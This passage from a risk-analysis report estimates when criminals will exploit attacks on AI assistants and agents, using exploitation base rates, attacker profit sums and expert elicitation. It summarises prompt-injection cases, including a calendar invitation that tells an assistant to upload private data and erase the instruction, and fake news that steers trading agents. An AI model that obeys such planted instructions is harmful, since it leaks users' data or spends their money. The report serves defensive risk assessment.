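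The date for documents is equally debatable. A team that cares only about criminals might reject the academics' hidden requests and instead use the fraudulent advertising page that Unit 42 described in March 2026, which would make the interval 37 months.

| Version of the data | Share unused after 29 months | Median |
|---|---|---|
| As in the dated table | 51% | Not reached |
| Add the pranks on the Twitter bot | 46% | 29 months |
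| Use the March 2026 fraud for documents and web pages | 63% | 37 months |
| Merge the two attack types that share a 2023 paper | 58% | Not reached |

The fraud date has a large effect because only two attack types remain under observation by month 37, and one of them arrives then. That arrival cuts the share remaining from 63% to 32%. Anyone quoting a median from data like this should also show at least one alternative version.

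The dates of first demonstrations are uncertain too. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already described planting instructions in memory, so a looser rule for what counts as a first demonstration would lengthen that interval from 21 months to 36. Dates of hostile use, by contrast, often make the recorded interval too long, because an attack may be discovered long after it began. If nobody noticed an attack, the table shows none, and the Kaplan-Meier method can't correct for that.

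Past predictions look better than they were because people remember that researchers warned of prompt injection and forget the warnings that came to nothing. Reviews of prominent cases can strengthen this impression. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) divide attacks into seven stages, from getting an instruction into the model to achieving the attacker's goal. They examine 36 "prominent studies and real-world incidents" and conclude that the threat is "not merely theoretical" because many attacks pass through four or more stages. (The figure is at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction.) But their count combines researchers' demonstrations with hostile incidents, so although it is good evidence that complex attacks work on real products, it can't show how often criminals use them. The trend they find towards more stages could mean that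 researchers are building more ambitious demonstrations.

The opposite mistake is to let a surge of new research make attacks look rare. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. In one attack, any browser extension could fake a mouse click and make Anthropic's browser assistant read the user's email. Adding four rows for these attacks to the table would reduce the share of attacks that had arrived from 40% to 29%, even though criminals' behaviour had not changed. The Kaplan-Meier figures would stay the same, because the new rows would leave the calculation before the first arrival at month 5.

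The table can't show whether attackers are getting faster, though they may be. Malicious tool servers took five months to arrive, while the three older attack types that arrived took between 21 and 29 months. But an attack first demonstrated in April 2025 could only appear as an arrival by August 2026 if it took 16 months or less. Slower attacks from 2025 are still among the waiting rows or haven't attracted attention yet.

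A team can avoid some of these problems by choosing its list before looking up the outcomes. The 2023 OWASP list would be a good starting point, because no one could have known then which risks would lead to attacks. The team could date every entry under written rules, keep the ones with no known hostile use, and repeat the search each year.

### The precedent of Spectre

Some vulnerabilities may never be exploited in real attacks. A well-known example from ordinary computer security is Spectre, a family of flaws in most modern processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory. A malicious program can measure those traces to work out data it has no permission to read, such as a password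 held by another program.

Researchers published working code that exploited the Spectre processor vulnerability, and manufacturers spent years on fixes, some of which slowed computers down. In 2021 a researcher found working exploits on the malware-sharing service VirusTotal, but they seem to have come from a commercial product for authorised security testing. More than eight years after Spectre was disclosed, there is no well-established public case of criminals using it to steal data.

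Someone who predicted in 2018 that criminals would soon exploit Spectre, a widespread and well-proven flaw, would have had good technical reasons but, on the public evidence, would have been wrong. Spectre leaves few traces when it works, so the unusually long wait doesn't prove that nobody has used it. Manufacturers' fixes may also partly explain the lack of known attacks, in which case the early warnings were useful even though the predicted crimes never came to light. The precedent is most relevant to attacks such as recovering text from embeddings, which also require technical skill and some earlier access to the victim's systems, but it is a poor guide to prompt injection, which anyone can attempt by typing a sentence.

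## Why attackers wait and what would change their minds

Spectre has been public for more than eight years, and criminals seem not to have used it. Sceptics expect most laboratory attacks on AI to go unused too. Criminals want money or data and use the easiest method that gets it, so an attack that works reliably for researchers may never be worth a criminal's time.

### The cheapest method that works

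Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns an older attack, the adversarial example. This is an input, such as a photo or a web page, changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers usually choose the changes by computing gradients, which measure how the model's answer shifts as each part of the input changes. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals do the same.

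Apruzzese and colleagues found no such incident in the AI Incident Database. They then studied data from a deep-learning system that a security company used to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. They found that most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the scammers had used decades-old tricks.

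A 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector helps explain why attackers wait. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it sends to the model, and the contest did too. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing. A criminal who cares more about hours than queries might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

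Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a decade of research on adversarial examples has shown little practical impact so far. They counted more than 7,700 citations on adversarial examples in image classification alone, but found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals had used gradient-based attacks to do harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to wear a mask instead. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intruders, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than reporting a new search, so it adds little evidence.

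Lukošiūtė and Swanda also looked at phishing emails, which language models can write cheaply and well. The FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Another count of phishing fell suddenly that spring, apparently because a service offering free web addresses had closed. If losing free addresses hurt scammers more than language models helped them, writing the emails was never their main expense. Making one step of an attack much cheaper may not make the whole attack more attractive.

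Raff, Benaroch and Farris extend the argument to other attacks in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). They consider poisoning unrealistic or impractical against an average company, and any attack that requires full knowledge of the model impractical. Someone with that much access usually has easier options. For example, an intruder who could secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily change the patient's record. Similarly, a thief who can copy a clinic's embeddings can often copy the notes they came from.

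These ratings are judgments, and at least one now looks wrong. Raff and colleagues thought it made little sense to steal a model by collecting its answers when a thief could build one instead. If US agencies are right that six Chinese companies distilled American models on an industrial scale, some companies have found copying worthwhile. It still makes sense to compare an attack with its alternatives, but the better option can change as models become more valuable.

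Raff and colleagues also calculated when a company should accept a less accurate model that resists attacks. If an attack does no more damage than an ordinary mistake, the loss of accuracy must be smaller than the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. If an attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the limit rises to almost nine points. The sceptics' case for leaving the model alone is therefore much weaker where a single attack could do a lot of damage.

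### Why researchers publish so many attacks

If criminals ignore most attacks, there must be another reason researchers write so many papers about them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, thinks academic incentives are a reason. Zhang classified the works cited by 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Across 15 other surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security conferences but only 1.12 to 1 at AI conferences.

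Researchers can publish an attack that worked once on one system, perhaps under favourable conditions. To publish a defence, they have to show that it withstands many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it, without making the product much worse. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so the published record probably makes systems look less protected than they are.

The ratios are weaker evidence than these explanations. Some of the reviews are about a particular attack, so they cite more papers on attacking. One review of attacks on models whose inner workings are hidden had a ratio of 34 to 1. Zhang also acknowledges the view that a young field may need to understand its threats before it can defend against them. Even so, the incentives are a good reason not to treat a burst of new attack papers as a sign that criminals are interested.

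### Calculating the attacker's profit

We can express the attacker's choice as a simple sum:

expected profit = success rate × targets × gain per success − cost

Suppose a criminal could send an injection to 1,000 agents and hijack 2% of them. If each hijacked agent yields $500, the attack brings in 0.02 × 1,000 × $500 = $10,000. If preparing it costs $20,000, the criminal loses $10,000.

Even a profitable attack won't appeal to a criminal who could make more from ordinary fraud in the same time. The next table uses an assumed profit of $15,000 from phishing. All the figures are illustrative.

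| Gain per success | Cost of the attack | Expected profit | Better than phishing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $20,000 | −$10,000 | No |
| $1,500 | $20,000 | $10,000 | No |
| $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 | No |
| $1,500 | $5,000 | $25,000 | Yes |

Either tripling the gain or cutting the cost makes the attack profitable, but phishing still pays better, so the criminal switches only when both have changed. A long quiet period could therefore end abruptly without any new discovery, because agents had slowly become more valuable and attacks cheaper.

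The number of targets also matters, especially if developing the attack is the only cost. At $500 per success, each target is worth $10 on average, so the criminal needs 2,000 targets to recover $20,000. At $1,500 per success and a cost of $5,000, 167 targets are enough. An attack that might never be profitable against one company's custom-built assistant could therefore be profitable, in a similar form, against a popular product.

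*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar sum to work out how good a defence must be. Attacking stops paying when the chance of blocking an attack exceeds

1 − cost ÷ benefit

In the last row of the table, the attack brings in $30,000 before costs. A new filter would have to stop more than 83% of the otherwise successful attempts to make the attack unprofitable. Stopping just a third of them would make phishing equally attractive, so an imperfect filter may be enough to make a criminal choose phishing instead.

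This works only on attackers who can choose another target. A spy who wants one company's files may accept a loss on every other target, and the person who slipped a deletion command into Amazon's coding assistant wanted to embarrass Amazon. The calculation is a guide to ordinary crime, so a negative result offers little reassurance to a team that expects other kinds of attackers.

### Agents with money and passwords

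Evidence about attackers' use of gradients is little help in predicting their use of prompt injection. At a 2022 seminar that led to the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Most people would write a prompt injection by guessing. They type a sentence, see what the model does and try another. If criminals prefer simple methods, prompt injection should appeal to them far more than computing gradients did.

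So the effort of writing an injection probably isn't what has held criminals back. Google points out that even when an injection worked, the AI system often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably, so attackers gained little. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 article about criminal forums, suggests that attackers have too little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint calls this speculation, but it is consistent with the low gain Google describes.

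In April 2026, Google forecast more frequent and sophisticated injections because of the same two changes listed in the table: AI systems are becoming more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and criminals are using agents to make attacks cheaper. The bug report that targeted Gemini's command-line tool that July is the kind of attack Google predicted, but one example is modest support, and the forecast is hard to check because it has no numbers.

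An attacker may gain little even from agents that can pay. The fake licence key that Zscaler found cost $3. If 2% of agents bought one, the scammer would need more than 83,000 agents to recover even $5,000. The website must have been very cheap to make, or the scammer was also relying on human buyers.

Passwords and access keys can be worth much more. In the Cline incident, one stolen key was enough to put unwanted software into a release that developers downloaded about 4,000 times. An average gain of $1,500 per success might come from 19 successes that earn nothing and one that earns $30,000. Attackers who expect an occasional large success may put up with many failures, so small early losses at other companies would be a poor guide to later losses.

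*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) is a rare attempt to estimate an attack's profit and cost. The researchers fed false news to language-model agents that trade on financial markets. A story that made an asset look attractive could lead an agent to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000, most of its $20,000 buying power. An attacker who bought the asset first could make about $10 per agent, or $10,000 if 1,000 agents read the same news feed. Generating the story cost less than a cent, and reaching more agents added no cost.

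The cost estimate covers only writing and posting the story. An attacker would also need money to trade with, a way into a feed that many agents trust, and some confidence that investigators wouldn't connect the trades with the story. For a real criminal, these could easily be bigger obstacles than the estimated cost. The study does show why shared sources of information are attractive to attackers, because reaching more agents increases the gain with little extra work.

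### How AI changes the cost

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers can accept a low success rate if AI lets them make enough attempts. The argument is about breaking into ordinary software, but it also applies to injections. Its weakness is that repeated attempts are easier to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, the first of which are meant to block large-scale attacks. Sending a million similar messages increases the number of targets but may also reduce the success rate.

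Some criminals don't pay for the AI they use. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a hacking tool sold in criminal forums runs on stolen keys, so the keys' owners pay for its use. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Forecasts that treat the price of running a model as a limit on attackers may therefore overstate attackers' costs.

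The more important change may be in skill. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on that ability in June. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

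It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing software offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

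If AI mainly speeds up exploitation, the danger increases most after someone publishes a flaw, and a team has less time to fix it. Attackers could also use unpublished flaws if AI makes them much cheaper to find. Epoch AI's evidence is much stronger for faster exploitation than for cheaper discovery.

The tests involved ordinary software, such as web browsers and Linux, and none measured how well a model writes prompt injections. They are relevant to language-model attacks mostly because of what a model could do after an injection succeeds. An injection might give a criminal control of one developer's computer, and a capable model could help extend that control to the company's network. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview had improved significantly at simulated attacks with many steps. This ability would increase an attacker's gain from each success and reduce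 the cost of the campaign.

### What criminals are selling

Proofpoint found criminals advertising tools that produce indirect prompt injections by hiding instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, including advertisements. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, so one theft of $500 would pay for three months.

The calendar invitations are probably the most worrying. Some email programs add an invitation to the calendar before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant might read it while summarising the day's meetings. One example contained an instruction to upload private data and then delete the instruction. The PDF tool looked less effective because it placed a command to send out all spreadsheets in a part of the file that an assistant might never read. Proofpoint doubted that this would work.

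Proofpoint examined the tools' output, which is good evidence that they exist and produce payloads but weak evidence that anyone has used them successfully. The sellers earn money from subscribers whether or not the payloads work on any assistant, and criminals who sell AI tools often exaggerate. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes many such advertisements whose claims its researchers hadn't confirmed. In one, the seller promoted a new version of an established hacking tool by advertising a connection to Claude that mainly made the tool more convenient. Some forum members were themselves sceptical of AI. Rapid7 likewise found little independent proof that criminal chatbots do what their sellers promise, and noted that the WormGPT name had long outlived the original product.

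Proofpoint sells email security, so it benefits if customers expect attacks by email. But it says that criminals have been slower to target AI systems than many security leaders expected, which makes its report more credible. The advertisements suggest that some criminals expect a market for injections.

### Whether quiet months make teams careless

The attacker's gain also depends on what teams allow their agents to do. Johann Rehberger, who showed that a document could plant false memories in ChatGPT, thinks teams become less careful the longer they go without a disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger's December 2025 essay on the blog Embrace The Red, draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. People had explained away signs of damage in cold weather because earlier flights had succeeded.

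Rehberger sees the same mistake in companies that let AI agents act on untrusted text. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they remove a check or stop asking a person to approve each action. They then treat the lack of a successful attack as evidence that the system is secure. Willison asked in response whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious, well-publicised financial harm.

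If Rehberger is right, attackers' inactivity makes later attacks more profitable. Suppose a company gradually gives its agents access to more accounts, and the gain from hijacking an agent rises from $500 to $1,500. In the earlier table, this would turn a $10,000 loss into a $10,000 profit, even if the cost of the attack didn't fall.

The evidence that this is happening is weak. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic made its coding agent's "auto mode" the default, so users have to approve fewer actions. Anthropic presents the mode as a protection against prompt injection, so the change may be replacing one safeguard with another rather than showing growing carelessness. A company can also give agents more access simply because the agents have become more useful.

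Many teams may never have been careful. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed research showing that developers often put functionality ahead of security. In one set of interviews, almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important, but 24% hadn't heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. That sample is too small to settle much, but ignorance explains both findings at least as well as a gradual loss of caution does.

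Researchers would need to follow the same teams over time to tell these explanations apart. They could record how many actions an agent may take without approval, how many exceptions the team has made to its rules, and when it last had a near miss. If Rehberger is right, exceptions should build up during quiet months and fall after a near miss. If ignorance is the main problem, the rules should be weak from the start, and training should help more than a near miss.

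When someone proposes removing a check because nothing has gone wrong, a company can run a simple version of this test by asking whether it would have noticed an attack. A year without a detected attack is at least some evidence of safety if the system logs everything the agent reads and does and somebody reviews the logs, but it is almost no evidence if nobody has been looking.

### Signs that the sum has changed

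Outsiders can rarely measure an attacker's costs or profits, but they can infer something about them from how criminals behave. Each sign in the next table is evidence only about the attack it concerns, since a market for email injections doesn't show whether poisoning training data is profitable.

| Sign | What it suggests about the sum | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals sell a tool for the attack | Others can attack without developing their own method | The tool may not work |
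| A researcher's published payload turns up in hostile messages | Development costs almost nothing | Another researcher may be testing it |
| Attackers tailor payloads to one product | The expected gain justifies some preparation | The author may be hoping for a bug bounty |
| The same operator returns with new targets and improved payloads | The attack has probably paid, or come close | Repeating a cheap attack costs little even if it fails |
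| Stolen money or data can be traced to the attack | The gain is real | The thief may have got in another way |

Advertisements alone are weak evidence that an attack works, but a seller who keeps subscribers for a year or raises the price probably has a working one. A seller who asks for a share of the proceeds instead of a fee would be even more convincing, because they earn nothing if the attack fails.

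Google saw little reuse of published payloads on the web and concluded that attackers hadn't yet used published research on a large scale. Widespread reuse would be a particularly clear sign that their incentives had changed. Copying a published prompt takes minutes, so if criminals began doing it in large numbers, the most likely reason would be that they now expected a worthwhile return.

Repeat campaigns are more informative if the attacker changes something each time. The same hidden text sent for months may come from a script someone forgot to switch off, but an attacker who rewrites the text after a product update is spending time on the attack and has presumably compared it with other ways of making money.

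Indirect prompt injection shows several of these signs. Criminals advertise tools, some payloads on GitHub name the target's own software, and Zscaler traced a series of similar websites to one operator. There is no good evidence of profit, since the operator's known wallet never received the sum the site requested. Given the signs already present, an email assistant that can send files or make payments deserves more attention than its lack of known victims suggests.

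None of these signs has appeared for recovering text from stolen embeddings. The clearest sign would be a criminal offering to buy embeddings without their source documents, because a buyer would have little use for them except to recover the text.

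## Estimating a probability with no past cases

Signs of criminal interest can help a team rank its risks, but the team needs at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend on each one. For an attack with no known victims, estimates usually start from a base rate, the share of similar vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

### How often attackers exploit a vulnerability

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, puts the ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to published CVE records at about 1.4% for 2026. For the first half of the year, it divided the 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities it learned of by the number of CVE records published in the same period (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). The ratio was still near 1.4% in mid-November, when the year's CVE records passed 100,000, about twice the total for 2025 (KIberblick, *100.000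 CVEs*, 2026).

The result only approximates the chance that attackers will exploit a new vulnerability, because the 495 include older vulnerabilities and attackers may exploit some of the new ones later. The ratio also falls when people publish more CVE records, even if attackers are just as active as before. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities has grown since then. In the latest half-year, that number rose by 10%, while the number of CVE records rose by 45%. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, doesn't calculate this ratio, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

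VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited 1% of 2025's vulnerabilities by the end of that year. The share is higher over a longer period. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found attempts against 6.4% of all 192,035 vulnerabilities published by the end of 2022, based on six and a half years of records. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study that found 5%.

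The estimate also depends on which vulnerabilities are counted as exploited. VulnCheck added 884 to its exploited list in 2025. Google counted 127 for that year (Greig, 2026, in *Google*), apparently because it included only those both disclosed and exploited that year. A team would do better to start from a range of 1% to 6% than from the single figure of 1.4%.

Garrity found that 28 exploited vulnerabilities were in AI products. For example, attackers used flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, to get into servers, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. These attacks were on ordinary software that runs AI, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers use prompt injection.

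### One flaw or a whole class

Even if attackers ignore most flaws, they may be quite likely to exploit at least one flaw of a given kind. If each of *n* flaws has an independent chance *p*, then

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 50 flaws with a 1.4% chance each, this is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. The answer depends heavily on the base rate.

| Base rate | Where it comes from | Chance that attackers exploit at least one of 50 |
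|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025's vulnerabilities, by the end of that year | 39% |
| 1.4% | VulnCheck's ratio for 2026 | 51% |
| 6.4% | Jacobs and colleagues' longer records | 96% |

Suppose 50 companies sell email assistants, each with its own flaw like EchoLeak. A prediction that attackers will never use the flaw in a particular product and a prediction that they will use at least one of the 50 could easily both be right.

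FIRST's *What is EPSS?* recommends the same calculation for estimating the risk to a server or a whole company from the risk of each vulnerability. The calculation assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, which is doubtful because attackers who have learned how one product works can try its other flaws with little extra effort. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that researchers published more than 100 CVE records for one medical-records program in November 2026. VulnCheck then set up decoys running the vulnerable software, and the first attacks came within a day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight of the program's flaws, from only 12 internet addresses. Language-model flaws may be even more closely linked, because the same payload may work on several products.

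Suppose there is a 10% chance that criminals take up a class of attack. If they do, they have a 14% chance of exploiting each of the 50 flaws, and if they don't, they exploit none. Each flaw still has a 1.4% chance of being exploited overall, but the chance that they exploit at least one is about 10%, compared with 51% if the flaws were exploited independently. If criminals do take up the attack, they would exploit about seven flaws on average, so a company with several affected products could suffer several attacks at once.

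### What a clean record can show

A team's own history is often more relevant than a general base rate. Suppose a company has run 100 email assistants for two years each, a total of 200 deployment-years, without a successful attack. If each assistant has a yearly chance *p* of being successfully attacked, the chance of seeing no successful attacks is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1.5% a year.

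The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of deployment-years without a case

The 1.5% figure is an upper bound, not a best guess. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. The bound applies to a single assistant. A company with 20, each facing a 1.5% risk, would have a 26% chance of at least one successful attack in a year if the risks were independent.

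The calculation assumes that the company would have noticed any attack. If it would notice only one attack in five, its 200 deployment-years count as only 40, and the upper bound rises to 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%.

Laplace's rule gives a single estimate instead of an upper bound:

estimated rate = (cases + 1) ÷ (deployment-years + 2)

With no cases in 200 deployment-years, the estimate is 1 ÷ 202, or about 0.5%. The rule starts by assuming that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. This assumption is strange for a rare attack, and it greatly affects the estimate when the record is short. After one quiet year, the rule gives a 33% chance of an attack in the next year. If the team treats the same year as 12 quiet months and applies the rule month by month, that chance becomes 48%.

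The team could instead start from what it knows about similar attacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes this as the Bayesian approach, which combines a prior belief with limited data. Suppose another attack on email assistants caused two cases in 100 deployment-years. The team thinks this evidence is half as relevant as its own, so it counts the evidence as one case in 50 deployment-years. After adding its own 200 deployment-years with no cases, it estimates a rate of 1 ÷ 250, or 0.4% per deployment-year.

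| Method | If the company notices every attack | If it notices one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Laplace's rule | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Prior from a similar attack | 0.4% | 1.1% |

This company's ability to detect attacks matters more than its choice between Laplace's rule and the prior. The prior has its own weakness, because someone has to choose the similar attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. A team that chose its comparison just after the Binance theft might well overestimate its risk.

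The same methods can estimate when anyone, anywhere, will first use an attack. By August 2026, self-spreading prompts had gone 29 months without known hostile use. Applied month by month, Laplace's rule gives a 29% chance of a first use in the following year, and the upper bound is about 70%. The ten attack types dated earlier in this report had four first uses in a combined 262 months of waiting, which suggests a chance of about 17%. These figures are too far apart to support a precise forecast, but all are too high for a company to ignore if a self-spreading prompt could do it serious damage.

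### When old data stops being useful

These calculations assume that the risk is constant from year to year, but attackers adapt and the technology changes. Suppose the company's assistants could only summarise email until recently, and only 20 of the 200 deployment-years come from assistants that can also send files. The other 180 provide little evidence about file theft, so the rule of three should use only the 20, which raises the upper bound from 1.5% to 15%.

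A hundred copies of the same assistant may not count as a hundred independent observations. If no criminal has tried to attack that product, all the copies have stayed safe for the same reason, and all of them could become targets in the same week. The expected profit from an attack can also change suddenly, for example when somebody publishes a working payload.

A team can decide in advance which events will make it discard or discount its old data. Reasonable choices include a new model, a new tool for the agent, access to another source of untrusted text, and a published exploit for a similar product. Without such a list, the team will be tempted to keep counting the years without an attack, because they make the risk look smaller.

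### How the Exploit Prediction Scoring System works

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, gives each CVE record its own probability of being exploited within 30 days instead of a shared base rate. To build the third version, Jacobs and colleagues used daily records of exploitation attempts from four organisations. The records came from honeypots and from intrusion-detection systems, which watch networks for known signs of attack. An attempt counted even if it failed or the target didn't have the vulnerability.

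The researchers combined these records with 1,477 other pieces of information about each vulnerability, including its age, its vendor, the words in its description, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published exploit code. They then trained a series of decision trees, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors.

EPSS was much better than severity scores at identifying which vulnerabilities attackers would try to exploit. A company that fixed every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or above would have covered 82% of those attacked in December 2022, but it would have had to fix 58% of all vulnerabilities on record. With EPSS, it could have covered the same share by fixing about 7%.

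EPSS's probabilities were also fairly accurate. Jacobs and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). EPSS scored 0.0162, where lower is better. Giving every vulnerability the average chance, about 4%, would have scored roughly 0.04.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes the current version of EPSS, which was released in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVE records. This version scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous one, on a test where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. Empirical Security helped create EPSS and sells support for it, but anyone can look up EPSS scores and compare them with later attacks.

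EPSS is much less useful for weaknesses in language models. It can't score a weakness that has no CVE record, which rules out prompt injection in general and most flaws in a company's own assistant. CERT/CC (2022) pointed out in a critique of EPSS's second version that misconfigurations never get CVE records, so an agent with too many permissions would have no score either. CERT/CC also estimated that only about 10% of vulnerabilities with CVE records had a signature, the pattern that lets an intrusion-detection system recognise an attack. These systems wouldn't normally recognise a prompt injection hidden in an ordinary business email, so EPSS may have little relevant data even when a CVE record exists.

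EchoLeak's 30-day score of about 7% shows how misleading the result can be. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) gives a formula for converting such a score into a yearly probability:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365 ÷ 30)

The formula gives a probability of about 60% for EchoLeak, which is hard to believe because Microsoft has already fixed the flaw. It assumes that the risk is the same every month and that each month is independent of the others. The score itself may reflect features that EchoLeak shares with other Microsoft vulnerabilities rather than any sign that attackers are interested in it.

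### Asking experts step by step

Where there are no useful records, a team can ask experts, but a single question such as "How likely is an attack?" tends to produce answers that nobody can check. Structured methods make the experts' reasoning easier to examine. The best known is the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to the RAND research institute in the 1950s. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified version called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The experts make their own estimates, then discuss them and revise them privately, and the organisers combine the results.

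Splitting the attack into steps helps because an expert on email filters may know nothing about how a model responds to injections. The next table uses invented figures for an outsider who tries to steal files through an email assistant. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Someone targets the assistant within a year | 20% | 10–40% |
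| At least one of their emails gets past the filters | 40% | 20–80% |
| The assistant follows the instructions | 10% | 2.5–40% |
| The files reach the attacker | 30% | 15–60% |

Multiplying the best guesses gives a yearly chance of 0.24%. Multiplying all the low figures gives 0.0075% and all the high ones 7.7%, but this range is probably too wide, because the experts are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at every step. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are unrelated, this gives a 90% range of roughly 0.04% to 1.5%. The range should be wider if one cause could affect several steps. For instance, a skilled attacker would be better at both getting past the filters and persuading the model.

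*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) divides an attack on a health-care assistant in a similar way. The attacker first gains control of what the model reads, in one of five ways, and then injects instructions directly or indirectly. The researchers scored these steps using CVE records for similar flaws as stand-ins. The scores can help a team compare routes into its system, but they measure how easy each step is, not how likely anyone is to attempt it.

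The method's practical difficulties are clearer in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which covers attackers who use language models rather than attacks on the models. The study described a criminal group attacking a large company, split the attack into six parts, and examined one of them, the chance that the group could create and install working malware.

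Seven experts completed the exercise. The researchers showed them five hacking tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its language model could do. They had 7.5 minutes to estimate alone, 5 to discuss and 2.5 to revise. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance without a model at 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could do the hardest tasks.

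The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question. People in a company could easily misread it too, so it is worth testing the wording on a colleague first. Giving everyone the same 25% may have narrowed the range of answers.

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which modelled nine kinds of attack. Nine experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of them, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine. The human experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack. The simulated experts' estimates gave a lower total risk than the humans' and expressed more certainty. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers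 for decisions yet.

*Scalable Delphi* argues for simulated panels on the grounds that small organisations can't afford human ones. Simulated panels may help find a step that everyone has forgotten. But if the ranges they give are too narrow, a team could be more confident than it would have been with no estimate.

A simple average is a reasonable first way to combine a real panel's answers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites research showing that simple methods work better than needlessly complicated ones, and that combining discussion with a mathematical average helps. The team should also keep the individual answers, because an average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that half the panel said 1% and the other half 19%. In the second case, the next step is to find out why the two halves disagree.

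### Public forecasts and their outcomes

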